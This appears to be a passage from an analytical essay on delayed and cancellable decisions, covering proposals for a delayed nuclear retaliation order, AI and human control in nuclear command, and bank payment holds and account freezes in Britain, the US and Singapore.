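People also miss rare things when they are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If the bank's reviewers missed scams at similar rates, they would release about 27 of the 90 scams, compared with about 6 if scams were common.

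Letting people change their answers may reduce errors. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, and the extra misses that occur when targets are rare largely disappeared. Many of those misses seem to have come from pressing "no" out of habit. But Van Wert and colleagues (2009) found that the extra misses persisted in a harder search that resembled baggage screening. A short interval between clearing a payment and releasing it would therefore let reviewers correct some slips, but probably wouldn't help with scams they never noticed.

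The most direct remedy is to place fewer holds and use them where a check could change the decision. Another is to mix in known test cases, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. This makes the target less rare and shows managers who has stopped looking. In a missile-warning centre, however, officers would need a quick and certain way to tell that a case was a test, because realistic test attacks on live screens caused the alarm of November 1979.

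## Delayed response to a nuclear attack warning

An American president who receives a missile warning has only minutes to choose between firing back and doing nothing. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, has proposed a third choice, an order to retaliate that takes effect hours later unless the president cancels it first. During the delay, the president would learn whether the attack was real. The main danger is that nobody manages to cancel the order after a false alarm.

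### Where the minutes go

Falcone and colleagues start with the half-hour flight of a Russian land-based missile and subtract the time American missiles need to leave their silos before it lands.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Flight of the incoming missile | about 30 |
| American launch sequence | at least 5 |
| Left for everything else | at most 25 |
| The president's share, by Blair's estimate | at most 10 |

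If the president uses all ten minutes, about 15 remain for everything that happens before the warning reaches the White House.

*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) describes what has to happen in the president's share of the available time. Officers connect the president to the command system and verify the president's identity. They explain what the enemy seems to want, what responses are available, and what each would do to civilians, allies and neighbouring countries. The president may want advice from people who are hard to find, and has to judge whether the warning is true. After watching many exercises, Winnefeld thinks a president would very probably still be uncertain at the end.

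Some attacks would leave less time. Chambers and colleagues worry most about a strike on the national leadership, because American radars and satellites are badly placed to track cruise missiles and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons. Better sensors might give a president time to escape. In a large missile attack, though, even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the missiles' flight time limits the warning time.

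### Launch under attack

*Launch under attack* means firing nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, before most of the incoming weapons land. According to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted it in 1979. Planners feared that thousands of Soviet missiles could destroy command posts and the Minuteman missiles in their silos, leaving the country unable to retaliate. The Soviet Union developed a similar capability. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) reports that in 1982 the Soviets first showed they could launch a land-based missile on warning.

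People have long argued about whether launch under attack is American policy. Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, thinks both sides are partly right. The United States keeps the option open because uncertainty about its response makes an attack harder to plan. But it has avoided committing to launch on warning, and has spent heavily on submarines that make a quick launch less necessary. The Congressional Research Service also notes that a president could delay the response.

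Falcone and colleagues reply that merely having the option to launch quickly creates pressure, because declining it becomes a deliberate choice with its own political and military consequences. This is plausible, but no president has yet faced that choice.

### Decide under attack

Winnefeld calls his alternative *decide under attack*. It would work like this:

1. A warning arrives, and the president is unsure whether it is true.
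2. The president orders a response that will begin a few hours later. It uses submarine missiles, bombers that take off right away, and any silo missiles that survive.
3. If the warning was false, the command system is still intact, and the president uses it to cancel the order before anything fires.
4. If the attack was real and the president survives, the president can change the response in light of new information.
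5. If the attack was real and the president is dead, the forces carry out the order.

A president who felt certain could still order an immediate launch.

A delay of a few hours is much longer than a missile's 30-minute flight, so by the end of it the warheads have either landed or not. This is much better evidence than a second radar reading, because a fault in the warning computers can put missiles on a screen but cannot destroy an airfield. Under the three-choice rule, this hold lasts until the evidence arrives. Most of the retaliatory forces can survive the wait because they are at sea.

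Sending the launch order early, as Winnefeld's plan does, also means that nobody has to send it after the enemy has attacked the command posts, as someone would if the president simply waited. Once the order is out, the president needs working communications mainly to cancel it. The president would need to cancel it only if nobody had attacked, and in that case the communications should still work.

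Falcone and colleagues, writing in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* in 2023, go further. They would replace launch under attack altogether with a policy of waiting for proof, such as agreement from more sensors or confirmation that a weapon has hit. They would also let the president choose which forces to include.

### The default is to fire

If nobody cancels the order before the hold ends, the missiles launch. Eisenhower's bombers had the opposite default, since they flew home unless someone told them to continue. Winnefeld can't use that default, because an enemy could then prevent retaliation by killing the president. He thinks it would be very difficult to get a usable order from a successor.

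Winnefeld admits that his default could fail. In his worst case, a false warning leads a president to order a delayed launch, and then either the whole command system breaks down in peacetime or the president becomes incapacitated with no successor at hand. The missiles would then start a nuclear war even though no attack had occurred. He considers this extremely unlikely because it would require several rare events at once.

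That is convincing if the events are independent, but they may not be. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of losing the means to cancel by coincidence is one in 100,000, and that one false warning in 1,000 comes from an attacker who has forged it and can also block the cancellation. The worst case is then about a hundred times as likely as it would be from coincidence alone. Falcone and colleagues recognise this weakness, but answer that several hours would give officials time to find another way to reach the forces, since a false attack would have left most of the equipment undamaged.

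The option of a delayed launch could also lead presidents to order more launches. Winnefeld argues that the option would improve the result whether the warning was true or false and whether or not the president would otherwise have launched. But today, a president who doubts a false warning can choose not to launch, and the incident ends as a close call. If a delayed launch were available, the same president might order one to be safe, and someone would then have to cancel it.

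Suppose that 1% of false warnings that reached a president would now end in an immediate launch. Suppose the new option prevented all of those launches, but presidents ordered a delayed launch after half of false warnings. The new arrangement would be safer only if fewer than 2% of cancellations failed. Winnefeld would expect far fewer failures than that, and he is probably right in peacetime. Designers would still need to test the failure rate by practising cancellations with submarine crews as seriously as launches.

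### Russia's Perimeter

Russia reportedly has a system that lets it retaliate after its leaders are dead. The Soviet Union built this system, Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, in the 1980s. By most published accounts, leaders switch it on in a crisis, and it then checks for nuclear explosions on Russian territory and for contact with the high command. If it detects explosions and can't reach the high command, officers in a bunker gain the authority to launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the missile forces.

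Russia has not published the system's design, and descriptions differ. Winnefeld calls it automated, while dpyne's *Debunking Trump's Claim He Rebuilt US Nuclear Arsenal* calls it semi-automated. Such a system can deter only people who have heard of it, and dpyne recounts how Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, reminded Donald Trump of the danger it poses.

Winnefeld stresses that his option would not be automatic, because the president would remain in control. This is true when the order goes out, since the president has chosen to retaliate against a particular reported attack. It is less true in his worst case, when the forces fire and nobody can intervene. If the published accounts are right, Perimeter's officers would still have to decide at that point whether to launch.

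Adding a check for explosions, like the one reported for Perimeter, would make Winnefeld's default safer. After a false warning there would be no explosions, so the order would lapse even if the president could not cancel it. But after a real attack, a message confirming the explosions would have to reach the submarines, and the early order was meant to avoid depending on such a message.

Each British prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Before opening one, a commander has to establish that the government is gone, reportedly by checking, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. Because the crew can look for evidence itself, it depends less on a message from a command post that may no longer exist.

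### The case for keeping prompt launch

Chambers and colleagues advise against giving up the ability to fire quickly. They describe three situations in which it might be useful:

- An enemy has used nuclear weapons in a regional war, and the United States wants to deter it from using more.
- An enemy is about to fire weapons that an American strike could destroy first.
- An attack is about to destroy American weapons or the means of commanding them.

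The first situation would probably allow hours or days. Launch under attack belongs to the third situation, which Chambers and colleagues consider the least likely and most dangerous.

They believe that prompt launch helps prevent such an attack in two ways. Russia can't be sure of destroying the silo missiles, because the silos may be empty when its warheads arrive. It also has to consider how an American president might react with only minutes to decide whether to fire hundreds of weapons.

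The second argument is uncomfortable because it makes the risk of a hasty decision part of the deterrent. Anything that helped a president stay calm would then weaken the deterrent. The risk also adds little deterrence if Russian leaders already expect the submarines to retaliate.

Chambers and colleagues also reject *de-alerting*, which means altering weapons so that nobody can fire them for hours or days. In a crisis, each side might rush to make its weapons ready again and be tempted to attack before the other had finished. This serious objection to de-alerting does not apply to Winnefeld's proposal, under which the weapons would stay ready and the president could still launch them at once. His proposal is therefore compatible with the study's main recommendation, but the version from Falcone and colleagues conflicts with that recommendation.

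Chambers and colleagues propose reducing time pressure by making the forces and the command system harder to destroy, and by looking harder for signs of an attack before any launch. To improve preparation, they want advisers to take part in regular exercises, with a former politician playing the president if the real one is too busy. They also propose a handbook setting out how each nuclear-armed opponent might escalate and what information the president would need. These measures seem sensible, but in the worst case they would only help a president use the same few minutes better.

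Ford makes a related argument for missile defences and a command system that could survive an attack. A president who could be confident of retaliating afterwards would have little reason to launch on a warning, even with the missiles still on alert.

An earlier exchange in *War on the Rocks* was about how to weigh the two dangers. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had defended prompt launch as a deterrent to surprise attack, and two authors proposed training crews to carry it out. In *Prove It*, McDonnell (2018) objected that nobody had compared the risk of a surprise attack with that of a mistaken launch, which such training might increase. He thought a surprise attack unlikely because the submarines alone could destroy any attacker. His demand for a comparison was reasonable, but he gave no figures for either risk. Neither did Chambers and colleagues when they later called a mistaken launch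 extremely unlikely.

### Current American guidance

The president's instructions for planning nuclear strikes are classified. The latest public summary is the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024). Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, explain that the report describes guidance President Biden reportedly issued in April 2024. Earlier guidance from 2013 directed the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it.

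The Pentagon is reviewing nuclear strategy again. *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that officials want to give the president more options. The additions they have discussed are mainly tactical weapons for regional wars, not a delayed response. *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, also wants to put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's weapons to limit the damage they could do. If he succeeds, one of the three reasons for responding quickly will weaken.

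The review will inform new presidential guidance. By law, Congress must receive a summary of the changes 60 days before they take effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*.

### What would survive an attack

The strongest argument for delay is that submarines could still retaliate after an attack. Chambers and colleagues see no credible threat to those on patrol. They consider Russia the only country with enough weapons to attempt a disarming strike, and they think such a strike would almost certainly leave much of the American force intact.

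Whether the silo missiles would survive is more disputed. Winnefeld accepts that a first strike would probably destroy them, but Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds survive. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before the attack, since many Russian silos would be empty. If that is correct, the original reason for launch under attack has mostly disappeared. Even if it is wrong, the submarines could still retaliate, though with fewer weapons.

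The command system is harder to judge. McDonnell describes ground, air and space links that would connect the forces to the president or a successor. If these links are as robust as he believes, a president can wait without issuing an order in advance. Winnefeld, who had direct experience of the system, doubts that it would work so well. The details that could settle this are classified.

Chambers and colleagues expect a nuclear crisis to grow out of a long conventional war, in which cyberattacks and strikes on satellites may already have damaged the warning sensors and communications. This complicates both views, because a false alarm would be more believable in those conditions and a cancellation would be less likely to get through. Winnefeld's worst case assumes that the command system fails in peacetime, but wartime may be a harder test of his plan.

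### Smaller arsenals

Waiting is riskier for a country with few missiles and no submarines that can hide. Chambers and colleagues describe circumstances in which the United States might attack North Korea's nuclear forces, perhaps before North Korea had used any. A North Korean leader who waited for proof of an attack could lose most of the arsenal.

But a mistaken launch would also be worse for such a country, because a far stronger enemy would retaliate. Under the three-choice rule, that weakens the case for firing early.

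Chambers and colleagues consider China's forces fairly survivable, though other researchers dispute this. IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* reports that outside analysts think China's faster warning and command systems could support launching its silo missiles on warning.

Mobile missiles can be scattered on warning instead of fired quickly. According to Ford, Soviet crews were believed to have a policy of driving their launchers from the garrison to positions surveyed in advance, and only then preparing to fire. Scattering protected the missiles without committing anyone to a launch.

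### How an opponent could use the delay

Winnefeld wants enemies to know about the delayed option so that they don't expect to escape retaliation by killing the president. They would then also know that the response might not begin for several hours.

An attacker could spend those hours striking airfields, ports and any remaining silos, though these strikes would do little to submarines already at sea. The attacker could also use cyberattacks to make a real warning look doubtful, hoping that a confused president would do nothing. Falcone and colleagues argue that a delayed order makes this tactic less attractive, because the president no longer has to be certain before arranging a response.

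An enemy might also exploit the ability to cancel. It might forge a cancellation, threaten to destroy more cities unless the president issued a genuine one, or claim that the first missiles were an accident. Neither proposal deals with these possibilities in any detail. Strict checks would make a cancellation harder to forge, but they would also make a genuine one more likely to fail after a false alarm.

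In a regional war, an enemy might use one nuclear weapon because it expected the United States to respond too slowly. Chambers and colleagues see this as a reason to be able to act promptly. But they describe time pressure of hours or days, so a delay of a few hours would probably do little to encourage such an attack.

### Precautions that look like preparations

Some steps that protect weapons also make an attack easier, and an adversary may not be able to tell which purpose they serve. Winnefeld would send bombers into the air right away. Because the bombers are off alert, commanders would have to prepare them earlier in the crisis, when the other side would be watching closely. After the false alarm of November 1979, a much smaller reaction drew a formal complaint from Brezhnev.

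Falcone and colleagues suggest that a president could keep the bombers grounded to reduce the danger of escalation if the warning proved false. Doing so would leave the bombers exposed if the warning was true. A delayed order to a submarine avoids much of this problem because an adversary is far less likely to notice the order.

Chambers and colleagues imagine American intelligence learning that North Korea is about to move its missile launchers out of their garrisons, which would make them harder to find. American leaders might see a last chance to destroy the launchers and would be most tempted to attack just before the move, even though North Korea might be moving them only for protection.

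Practising dispersal in calm times would make it look more ordinary. It would also make preparations for a real attack easier to disguise.

### AI in warning and command

By late 2026, AI was entering work surrounding nuclear decisions, though public sources don't show how far. Agahi describes current American warning systems as semi-automated. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* lists intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support among the emerging uses of AI across the nuclear enterprise, and calls for independent reviews of how these systems could fail. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems to process more information faster.

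Many experts worry that using AI to assess warnings will leave leaders less time to respond, a concern also raised at a forum covered in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). A quicker assessment could give a president extra minutes, since AI can't make a missile already in flight arrive sooner. But leaders would lose time if militaries used the faster analysis to plan faster attacks. They could also lose the chance to check a warning. In a fictional scenario by Falcone and colleagues, an operator has less than two minutes to report an alarm, and new software hides the raw data he previously examined.

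Delaying the response to a warning would help with false alarms even if the AI was unreliable, because the decision to respond would be based mainly on whether warheads arrive, which doesn't depend on the AI's output.

### Human control without a minimum time

Congress declared in Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The policy still allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to Encode AI's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. FCNL's *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a stricter provision, passed by the House, that would have banned spending on launches by autonomous systems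 without meaningful human control.

In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control. The wording varies, and Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition.

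In the preamble to resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows". In the operative paragraphs, it demands human control and oversight and urges nuclear states to publish policies on it, but sets no minimum time for a decision.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control and warned about AI in command systems. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

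A president could approve an AI's recommendation after 30 seconds without clearly breaking any of these commitments. The American promise may matter more for a delayed response, because it covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it. If forces can fire when nobody can cancel the order, a human has started the process but can't stop it. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would change both how long a person has to decide and who decides.

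## Temporary holds on payments and accounts

Unlike a president with a missile warning, a bank can stop a suspicious payment before the money leaves, and it faces much the same decision every day, so it can learn from its mistakes. The main danger is a hold that goes on too long. An honest customer can usually put up with a payment arriving a day late. But if the bank freezes her whole account for a month, she may miss her rent and lose her home, and lifting the freeze won't get it back.

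### From a score to a release, a refusal or a freeze

Suppose a customer in Britain orders a £2,000 transfer to a new payee on a Thursday. The bank's fraud model gives it a high score, so the bank's software keeps it out of the Faster Payments system. HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* give the bank until the end of Friday to establish reasonable grounds for suspecting that somebody has deceived her. By then it must also tell her about the delay, the reasons for it and what it needs from her. It can hold the payment until the end of the following Wednesday, the fourth business day after her order, but only for as long as its enquiries require.

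The bank releases the payment if her answers satisfy it. Otherwise it can refuse, though according to a policy note on the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's website, it must normally give its reasons. A refusal need not be final, because she still has the money and can try again through another bank. This helps her if the payment is legitimate, but it also gives a scammer who is still on the phone with her another chance to get the money.

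Banks usually freeze an account because of a different suspicion. In a case before Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, HSBC blocked a customer's account in July 2025 after another bank sent it a fraud alert about two payments into the account. HSBC wanted to make the customer get in touch and to stop the money from leaving.

A bank delays an outgoing payment to protect the account holder, but it freezes an account that has received suspicious money to protect somebody else. In the second case, the account holder may be a *money mule*, a person who lets criminals move stolen money through her account, so the bank has much less reason to believe her explanation.

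| Step | What it stops | Likely cost to an honest customer | What undoing it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a payment | One transfer | A late payment or a lost purchase | Usually very little |
| Freezing an account | Rent, bills and food shopping, and sometimes wages | Debts and missed payments | Whatever the missed payments led to |
| Closing an account | The whole relationship | Finding a new bank and moving wages and bills to it | She may have to apply again as a new customer |

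A freeze can also turn into a closure. In a case before the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, HSBC restricted a customer's account during a review on 9 December 2025. On 13 March, 94 days later, it wrote to say it had decided to close the account. An adjudicator acknowledged her frustration but did not recommend upholding her complaint.

### Honest customers stopped for each scam

Banks rarely publish how many honest payments they stop. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge et al., 2018) cites an estimate that only one in five card transactions flagged as fraud is fraudulent.

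The ratio depends heavily on how common scams are. Customers of Britain's largest banking groups reported between 30 and 131 scam payments per million, depending on the bank. Suppose a model at the bank with the highest scam rate catches 70% of scams and stops four honest customers for each scam it catches. It would then flag only about 0.037% of genuine payments. The table shows what happens if the bank with the lowest scam rate uses the same model.

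| Per million payments | Bank with the most scams | Bank with the fewest scams |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 131 | 30 |
| Scams caught | 92 | 21 |
| Honest customers stopped | 367 | 367 |
| Honest customers stopped per scam caught | 4 | 17.5 |

The result is only an illustration, because the four-to-one ratio comes from cards and the base rates come from bank transfers, but it can help a bank decide how to respond to a flag. If the average scam is £2,000 and the hold always stops it, the second bank's holds are worthwhile as long as each honest customer loses less than about £114. A phone call and a payment that arrives a day late will usually cost less than that, while a month without access to wages will usually cost far more, so the same flag can justify delaying a payment without justifying an account freeze.

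The limit falls to £57 if half the victims insist on paying anyway. Better models would help by reducing false alarms. Wedge and colleagues added information about each card's past behaviour and cut false alarms by 54% in a test on 1.85 million transactions.

### Three sets of time limits

The table compares the British delay with two longer holds. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* applies to the American brokerage firms that FINRA regulates. Singapore's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (LawPlayer, 2025) lets the police issue a *restriction order* that blocks a scam victim's own banking transactions.

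| | UK payment delay | FINRA Rule 2165 | Singapore restriction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The payer's bank | The brokerage firm | A police or Commercial Affairs officer |
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting a client who is 65 or older, or an adult whose impairment prevents self-protection | Reason to believe the person will give money to a scammer, and that the order is necessary to protect them |
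| What stops | One payment | A withdrawal or a securities trade | Transfers, withdrawals and new credit |
| Maximum length | End of the fourth business day after the order | 15 business days, then 10 more, then 30 more | 30 days, with up to five extensions of 30 days |
| Notice | By the end of the next business day, unless telling the customer is illegal | Within two business days, to the account's authorised users and a trusted contact, but not to suspects | Left to separate regulations |
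| Appeal | None in the regulations | None in the rule, though a court or state agency can end the hold | To the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final |
| Default after the hold | The bank has to pay or refuse | The hold expires | The order lapses |

The holds differ in length mainly because they allow time for different things. A British bank needs time to reach its customer. An American firm may need a state agency to investigate, so its hold can last up to 55 business days, or 11 weeks. A Singaporean officer may be trying to convince someone who doesn't believe there is a scam. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) calls the order a last resort, after other attempts at persuasion have failed. By default, the order goes to all seven of the country's major retail banks, so the victim can't use another account.

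The right to object is weak in all three systems. A British customer can complain, but her bank normally has 15 business days to reply, by which time the delay is long over. In Singapore, the order stays in force during an appeal. This makes sense if the person appealing is still under a scammer's influence, but a mistaken order goes on doing harm until the Commissioner decides.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) proposed raising the maximum hold to 145 business days, or 29 weeks. In a 2020 survey, about 53% of firms said they had been unable to resolve at least one matter within 25 business days. The survey doesn't show how often this happens, because it counted firms rather than cases. Investigations of financial exploitation can take more than a year. The American Securities Association, an industry group, warned that long holds could lock older clients out of their accounts, according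 to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026).

Under the January proposal, a firm could add each further 30 days to the hold on a client's money only if it had asked the agency about the case and received no answer. British money-laundering law has the opposite default. A bank that suspects a transaction involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent, and if the agency doesn't reply within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. A slow agency therefore harms the client under the American default and victims of crime under the British one. Either default could be right, depending on how often the suspicion is correct, but the agency's failure to answer before an extension gives no reason to expect an answer during it.

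FINRA also proposed a short delay, called a "speed bump," for customers of any age. In January it preferred a limit of five business days to ten, because a longer delay could cost investors more and would interfere more with their choices. But the plan it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2026 set the limit at ten.

### When the payment takes ten seconds

Payments often move much faster than the law requires. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, a British payment must in most cases reach the other account by the end of the next business day, but a Faster Payments transfer usually takes seconds. British banks could therefore legally delay a payment briefly for checks even before the 2024 change, which added about three business days to the time allowed.

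The European Union's rules on instant payments leave almost no time for a hold. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds, at any hour. That is too short to phone the customer, so the bank's software must either pay or refuse. It can check the payee's name against the account number before the customer confirms, but it can't hold an instant transfer for hours once the ten seconds have begun.

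A hold can also come after the transfer. In Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, the recipient's bank can block suspicious incoming money for up to 72 hours. The payment still arrives in seconds, but the recipient can't spend it. The block works only if the bank acts before a money mule sends the funds on. The British regulations cover only outgoing payments. For incoming ones, the Financial Conduct Authority has set out when a bank can rely on an older provision that excuses delays caused by other legal duties.

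### Whether delays stop scams

EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* reports that the minister who announced the British change said it would give banks time to "break the fraudster's spell". This is plausible, since the FBI lists false urgency among scammers' most common tactics. A delay should help most against someone who pretends to be a police officer and demands money within the hour. It should help less against a fake romance or investment that has gone on for months, because four more days won't seem strange to the victim.

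There is little direct evidence. A 2020 FINRA review concluded that FINRA's protections for older clients were helpful, but it relied on feedback from firms and other interested parties and did not compare similar clients with and without a hold.

Goh (2026), a senior minister of state for home affairs, said in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that reported scams in Singapore fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and losses fell by 17.9%. Restriction orders can't explain much of this. Singapore has about 90 scam reports a day, but the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports only 12 orders by 15 February.

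Three of those orders had ended. The police lifted one because they judged the person was no longer at risk. The other two ran out after the maximum of five extensions, about six months in total. Three cases prove little, and the figures don't show whether those two people then paid a scammer. But the cases are a reason to doubt that a longer hold will eventually persuade everyone.

A hold can also begin too late. Parliament heard about a 68-year-old man who thought he was working remotely for a real company. By the time officers reached him, he had sent about S$128,000, or 80% of his savings, and was about to send another S$64,000 that he had borrowed. A hold at that point could have saved only the borrowed money.

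### Coaching the customer

Scammers tell victims what to say to bank staff, and Goh expects them to coach money mules through appeals too. A coached victim might give her bank a friendly, consistent but false answer, such as that the transfer is for a new kitchen.

Suppose one in 18.5 held payments (about 5.4%) is a scam, as at the second bank above, and 95% of honest customers give a convincing explanation when the bank calls. The explanation rates in this example are invented. If 20% of victims also give a convincing explanation, hearing one lowers the chance of a scam from 5.4% to 1.2%. If coaching raises the victims' rate to 80%, the chance falls only to 4.6%, so the bank learns almost nothing from the call.

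Asking the customer whether she really wants to make the payment is a poor test, because a scam victim often does want to. SingaporeLegalAdvice reports that 86% of Singapore's scams in the first half of 2024 involved victims who transferred the money out of trust. A better check uses evidence that the scammer can't control. The bank could ring the builder on a number it found itself, or describe the scam it suspects and let the customer recognise it. Under FINRA's proposal, firms would do something like the second, using the delay to talk to customers away from the scammer and teach them about such schemes.

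Fraudsters also adapt to any fixed rule they can discover. If a bank holds only payments above £1,000, they will ask for £900. If the hold lasts four days, they can warn the victim to expect it, which makes them look knowledgeable. Goh used a similar argument when he rejected requiring a minimum payment before the law presumes that people who supply online accounts to criminals know what they are doing. He said mules would try to stay below whatever figure the law set.

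### When a reversible freeze does permanent harm

Kyle Horn, a precious metals dealer in San Diego, says Bank of America almost ruined his business by suddenly closing his account with about $50,000 in it. Eighteen months later, he was suing to get the money back (Place, 2026, *Frozen or stolen?*). This is one side of an unresolved dispute, and the bank may have had good reasons. But if Horn is right, returning the money would not undo the damage to his business.

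The harm from a freeze jumps on particular dates, such as the day rent is due or a house purchase has to go through. If rent is due on the 1st, a ten-day freeze may do almost no harm if it ends on the 30th but a good deal if it ends on the 2nd. A bank that wants its freezes to stay reversible should therefore schedule its review before the customer's next important payment. The legal maximum length of a freeze is a poor guide to when that review should happen, because it doesn't take into account when each customer's payments are due.

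CBS News' *What happens to your direct deposit if your bank account is frozen* warns that a freeze can also complicate wage payments and put some of the money at risk. CBS News' *What happens to pending transactions when your bank account is frozen* says a freeze can disrupt payments already under way. Both articles are about freezes by debt collectors, but a customer whose bank suspects fraud would face similar problems.

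One remedy is to stop only the suspicious payments. Under FINRA's January proposal, a firm that restricted a whole account would lose the rule's legal protection unless it let legitimate payments through, such as regular bills. Singapore instead requires customers to ask the police for access to money. Of the 12 people under restriction orders, 10 asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved it. The government considered finer controls, such as spending limits, but set them aside after banks said their systems would need major changes.

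That decision is understandable for 12 people, but it may work less well under the Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026). Singapore passed the bill on 9 September 2026, according to Sun (2026) in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*. It creates an *account disabling order*, which lasts up to 30 days and allows one extension of the same length. The police need only suspect that someone has used the account, or will use it, for a scam. They can also order a bank to disable every account that meets a set of conditions, such as a certain number of transactions in a certain period.

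If one innocent account in 1,000 met the conditions, a bank with five million accounts would disable about 5,000 innocent ones. Their owners could apply to the police for living expenses, and Goh promised to enable access as quickly as possible. But a case-by-case process that worked for 12 people might be very slow for 5,000. Two members of parliament suggested letting everyone make basic payments up to a daily limit and keeping full freezes for clearly high-risk cases. That would let some stolen money out but make mistakes much less harmful.

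### A cost that hardly anyone counts

It is hard to find out how many freezes are mistaken. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 31,300 complaints about fraud and scams in 2025, according to MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025*. About 20,000 came from people who had authorised a payment as part of a scam, so most of the complaints are about payments that should not have gone through and are little help in estimating how often legitimate payments are frozen.

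Individual decisions don't fill the gap, because an ombudsman judges whether the bank behaved fairly, and a bank can do that and still freeze an honest person's money. In the HSBC case from July 2025, the ombudsman said that inconvenience doesn't necessarily mean the bank did anything wrong. In another Financial Ombudsman Service case, the ombudsman found that Barclays had acted fairly in blocking a customer's accounts, although the bank admitted that other parts of its service fell short.

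FINRA acknowledges that holds can lead to missed investments and other disruption, but says it cannot estimate how much. This harm from the hold itself is *h* in the three-choice rule. If nobody measures *h*, a bank will be tempted to treat it as close to zero, which will make holds look worthwhile at almost any probability of fraud.

### Learning when the outcome is missing

If 100 in every million payments are scams, a bank that sends a million payments a day handles about 3,000 scams a month. It can therefore change a threshold, compare the results within weeks and change it again. By contrast, the American missile-warning system had four serious alarms in 18 months, and none was an attack.

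However, its records of what happened are unreliable. Some victims never report a scam, and some reports are dishonest. In a survey described in PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars, about twice the share of a year earlier. Banks also misjudge real cases. The ombudsman overturned 34% of the 3,372 Monzo fraud cases that reached it in a year, according to Eastern Eye's *Monzo wrongly rejected over 1,000 fraud complaints last year, data suggests*. Those were refund disputes from customers unhappy enough to complain, so Monzo's overall error rate is probably lower.

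When a bank refuses a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was a scam, because an honest customer may give up or pay another way. If the bank records every refusal as a fraud prevented and retrains its model on those records, the training data will count the model's false alarms as correct. The model will then refuse more payments like them, and the bank's figures will seem to improve.

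A low number of appeals can mislead in the same way. Singapore's police issued more than 70,000 orders to block websites in 2026 and received only six requests to reconsider. Goh cited this as a sign that the program that will issue such orders is accurate. It may well be, but scammers have little reason to appeal, and an honest owner abroad might not know about the block or how to challenge it. Six requests are consistent with an error rate of 1%, which would mean about 700 sites were wrongly blocked.

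A bank can estimate how often its refusals are right by releasing a small random sample of the payments it would have refused. Suppose it would refuse 2,000 small payments a month. It releases 100 of them at random, promises to reimburse any victims, and finds that 20 were scams. The share of scams among all 2,000 is then probably between 13% and 29%, so most of the refusals would have stopped honest customers. However, the bank would be knowingly letting some scams through, and reimbursement doesn't make up for everything a victim goes through, so the test would be hard to defend for anything but small amounts.

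A hold can reveal some of the same information with less harm. During the hold, a customer may check with the supposed payee and discover the scam, or produce an invoice that proves the payment is genuine. Either way, the bank gets a case labelled as fraudulent or genuine, which it might not have got if it had refused the payment immediately.

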